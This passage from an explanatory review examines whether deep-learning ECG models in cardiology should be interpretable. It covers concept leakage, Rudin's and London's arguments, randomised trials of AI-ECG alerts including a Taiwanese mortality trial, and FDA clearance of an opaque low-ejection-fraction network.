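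For example, a network might score most wide QRS complexes at 0.90 but give 0.91 when the patient seems old. The second stage could use that difference to predict death, while the doctor would see only "wide QRS complex". Researchers call this leakage. Rounding every score to yes or no would prevent it in this example, but would also discard information about how wide the complex is.

Jia and colleagues' model compresses an ECG into 32 numbers, in groups named for blood supply, structure and conduction. The part that detects conduction problems receives only the eight conduction numbers. This design limits which numbers can affect each diagnosis, but it does not show that those eight numbers describe conduction. All three groups come from the same summary of the ECG, which the team designed to include context such as age.

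When Jia and colleagues assigned the groups to diagnoses arbitrarily, the AUC stayed within 0.0034 of the original. They conclude that the medical grouping makes decisions traceable without reducing accuracy. The result also suggests that training makes each group encode whatever its diagnosis requires, regardless of the group's name.

Researchers can also test an opaque network for known concepts after training. *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2023) tested two network designs this way. Both relied on the QRS changes of left bundle branch block, the high voltages of thickened heart muscle and the Q waves of a heart attack, each in the expected direction. Like linear probes, these tests can only find patterns that people have already named.

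A doctor can check an opaque prediction for an individual patient only against another test or the eventual outcome. *Translating Deep Learning to Clinical Practice* (Hakim, Lee and colleagues) describes a network that flags 85.8% of people with a low ejection fraction and leaves 83.0% of the others unflagged. If 5% of patients have the condition, only about one in five flagged patients will have it, but an ultrasound can quickly rule it out in the other four. No test can confirm a prediction that someone will die suddenly within a year, so errors in that prediction are much harder to notice.

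### Whether high-stakes models should be readable

Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions, instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. An explanation cannot match the opaque model everywhere, or it would be the model itself. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proving that no readable model has similar accuracy.

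She thinks accuracy and readability often do not conflict when the inputs are meaningful measurements. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved predictions much more.

The ECG evidence supports this only in part. Individual voltages are not meaningful measurements in her sense, and at Stanford the short formula's AUC was 0.08 below the network's. The Boston study also found that its most readable models performed substantially worse. But in UK Biobank, a single T-wave measurement outperformed the Stanford network. Whether a readable model is accurate enough to satisfy Rudin's rule therefore depends on where doctors will use it.

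She also objects that doctors often know things that are not in the model's data, and with an opaque model they cannot tell how much to adjust its estimate. Suppose an ECG network flags an 85-year-old. The doctor might raise the estimated risk because of the patient's age, but the network may already have inferred age from the trace, in which case the doctor would count it twice. With the short formula, the doctor can see that age is not an input, although some of the measurements change with age.

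Rudin does accept opaque models as tools for discovery. The network that led to the slur in lead aVL fits that role.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) share her distrust of explanations but would not require them. They argue that current methods are unlikely to give doctors trustworthy support for decisions about individual patients, and that rigorous internal and external validation is a more direct way to make models safe. *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute article on a talk by Ghassemi, describes explanations as useful for auditing systems for flaws and biases.

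Networks that differed only in their starting weights produced quite different ECG heat maps, which supports their doubts. Validation also has limits, besides missing shortcuts common to every test site. It showed that the Stanford network failed in UK Biobank, but not why, so a hospital could not tell in advance whether it would have the same problem.

The philosopher Alex London argues that doctors already use treatments without being able to explain them. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. London concludes that evidence of accuracy on a specific task should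 count for more than an explanation, and that preferring simpler but less accurate models puts patients at risk.

The history of Brugada syndrome gives this some support, because doctors long dismissed a sign they could see. However, a network's input changes with the machine, its filters and electrode placement, whereas a lithium tablet is the same in every hospital. London would respond by restricting each model to uses that researchers have tested and continuing to check its accuracy.

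An accurate model can also lead to bad decisions. London discusses a pneumonia model that predicted a low risk of death for people with asthma, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. He considers the prediction correct for patients who receive that care, but using it to decide who needs care would be dangerous.

If hospitals treated heart attacks with a raised ST segment especially quickly, an ECG model could learn to predict a lower risk of death for those patients. Validation against recorded deaths would not reveal a problem, because the predictions would be right. If the model were a short formula, a doctor would notice that a raised ST segment lowered the risk score. This is the strongest case for readability, because the problem lies in how doctors would use the prediction, and more data of the same kind would not expose it.

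### Randomised trials

A randomised trial tests whether giving doctors a model's output changes what happens to patients. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 trials, including these tests of ECG networks. The two stethoscopes record an ECG as well as heart sounds.

| Trial | Patients | What the network looked for | Result, with 95% confidence interval |
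|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2021 | 22,641 | Low LVEF | More diagnoses, odds ratio 1.32 (1.08 to 1.61) |
| Nigeria, 2024 | 1,195 | Weak heart during or after pregnancy | Odds ratio for diagnosis 2.12 (1.05 to 4.27) with a stethoscope, 1.75 (0.85 to 3.62) with a 12-lead ECG |
| Taiwan, 2024 | 43,234 | ST-elevation heart attack | Treatment 14 minutes faster |
| Taiwan, 2024 | 15,965 | High risk of death | Fewer deaths, hazard ratio 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
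| Taiwan, 2025 | 13,631 | Low LVEF | More diagnoses, hazard ratio 1.50 (1.11 to 2.03) |
| Taiwan, 2025 | 520 | Atrial fibrillation | More diagnoses, hazard ratio 1.40 (1.03 to 1.90) |
| United Kingdom, 2026 | 1,553,175 | Heart failure, atrial fibrillation and valve disease, with a stethoscope | No clear change in heart failure diagnoses, rate ratio 0.94 (0.86 to 1.02) |

The American trial, EAGLE, randomised 120 primary care teams. Within 90 days, doctors diagnosed a low LVEF in 2.1% of patients whose teams received the network's results and 1.6% of the others, according to *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*. A positive result triggered an email that suggested an ultrasound. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that doctors who neither ordered one nor explained why not received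 further emails. These reminders may account for part of the effect.

In the 2025 Taiwanese trial for low LVEF, doctors found more cases without ordering more ultrasounds. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports that 17.1% of patients had ultrasounds with the network and 17.3% without it. The alerts probably helped doctors choose better which patients to send for ultrasound. Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly (4.3% with the network and 4.5% without it), but 30 days is a short time for earlier treatment of a weak heart to save lives.

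In *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combined these two trials with the Nigerian one. Screening increased diagnoses by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one extra case for every 204 people screened. Ong and colleagues also found a 36% increase from the same trials, but their interval was 0% to 85% because they used a more cautious method for small numbers of trials.

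Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as high in their text but low in their table. The low rating is easier to defend because doctors knew which patients had alerts. In Nigeria, everyone in the network group also had an ultrasound as part of the trial, which could itself have found more cases. Two further trials, AIM ECG-AI and ELEGANT, had not reported results by September 2026.

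The British trial tested the stethoscopes on a much larger scale. Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* reports that 96 practices received them and 109 continued with routine care. The main analysis counted every patient registered at those practices, including people whom no doctor had examined with the device. Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* reports that the technology worked well. The trial's result does not contradict this, because an accurate network cannot raise the number of diagnoses much if few patients have the test.

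### The alert that lowered mortality

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports the trial with the most important outcome, death from any cause. In *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving*, Topol writes that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI he had reviewed aimed mainly to reduce deaths. The researchers randomised 15,965 patients of 39 physicians at two hospitals in Taiwan. When the network rated a patient in the alert group as high-risk, the physician received a warning. Physicians treating the control group received no report.

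Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% of the control group had died, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. That is about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio reaches 0.99, so the true benefit could be very small. But the reduction occurred mainly in patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90), as one would expect if the warnings caused it.

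Patients with high-risk ECGs also received more intensive care in the alert group, according to HCPLive (2024). Of these patients, 0.2% died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% of high-risk patients in the control group. This 93% reduction is probably an overestimate, because it is based on few deaths and has a wide confidence interval (44% to 99%).

The trial shows that the alerts helped patients in these hospitals, but not which features of the ECG made the alerts useful. According to The Educated Patient's *ECG Alerts Powered by AI Could Reduce Deadly Cardiac Events*, physicians received a warning that the ECG indicated a high risk of death, with a request to "intensively attend to the patient's conditions". The warning did not mention a specific wave or disease. Physicians would have received the same message whether the network used hidden signal, familiar measurements or the patient's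 apparent age.

Even a shortcut could have saved lives. If the network had recognised a portable ECG machine that staff used mainly for very ill patients, the alert would still have directed attention to people who needed it, but it would have stopped doing so once the hospital bought new machines.

A trial could test the value of the waveform by comparing the network's alerts with those from a model that uses measurements, age and sex. The two models would probably flag many of the same patients, given the modest gap between such models in Alberta. If the network's alerts saved more lives, the waveform would have added something useful, but researchers would need other tests to identify what that was.

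The trial of alerts for heart attacks leaves a similar question open. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, note that a raised ST segment alone identifies only 43.6% of blocked coronary arteries. The network may have detected blockages that don't raise the ST segment, or it may only have recognised raised ST segments before a busy doctor looked at the trace, though patients benefit from faster treatment in either case.

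Trial results also apply only to the software that researchers tested. Ong and colleagues found that trial reports often omitted the algorithm's version. Without it, a hospital cannot tell whether it would be buying the same network or a retrained one that might rely on different features.

### Clearance without a readable model

In the United States, a model does not have to be readable to reach the market. In 2021, *Beware explanations from AI in health care* noted that a substantial proportion of the AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved used models that people cannot interpret.

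The low-LVEF network of Hakim and colleagues has FDA clearance through the 510(k) route, which requires a maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The team says the evidence supporting clearance was the network's accuracy in an independent group of patients and its similar results across demographic groups. This evidence bears on whether the network detects a low ejection fraction in new patients, but does not establish that doctors will act on the result or that patients will live longer.
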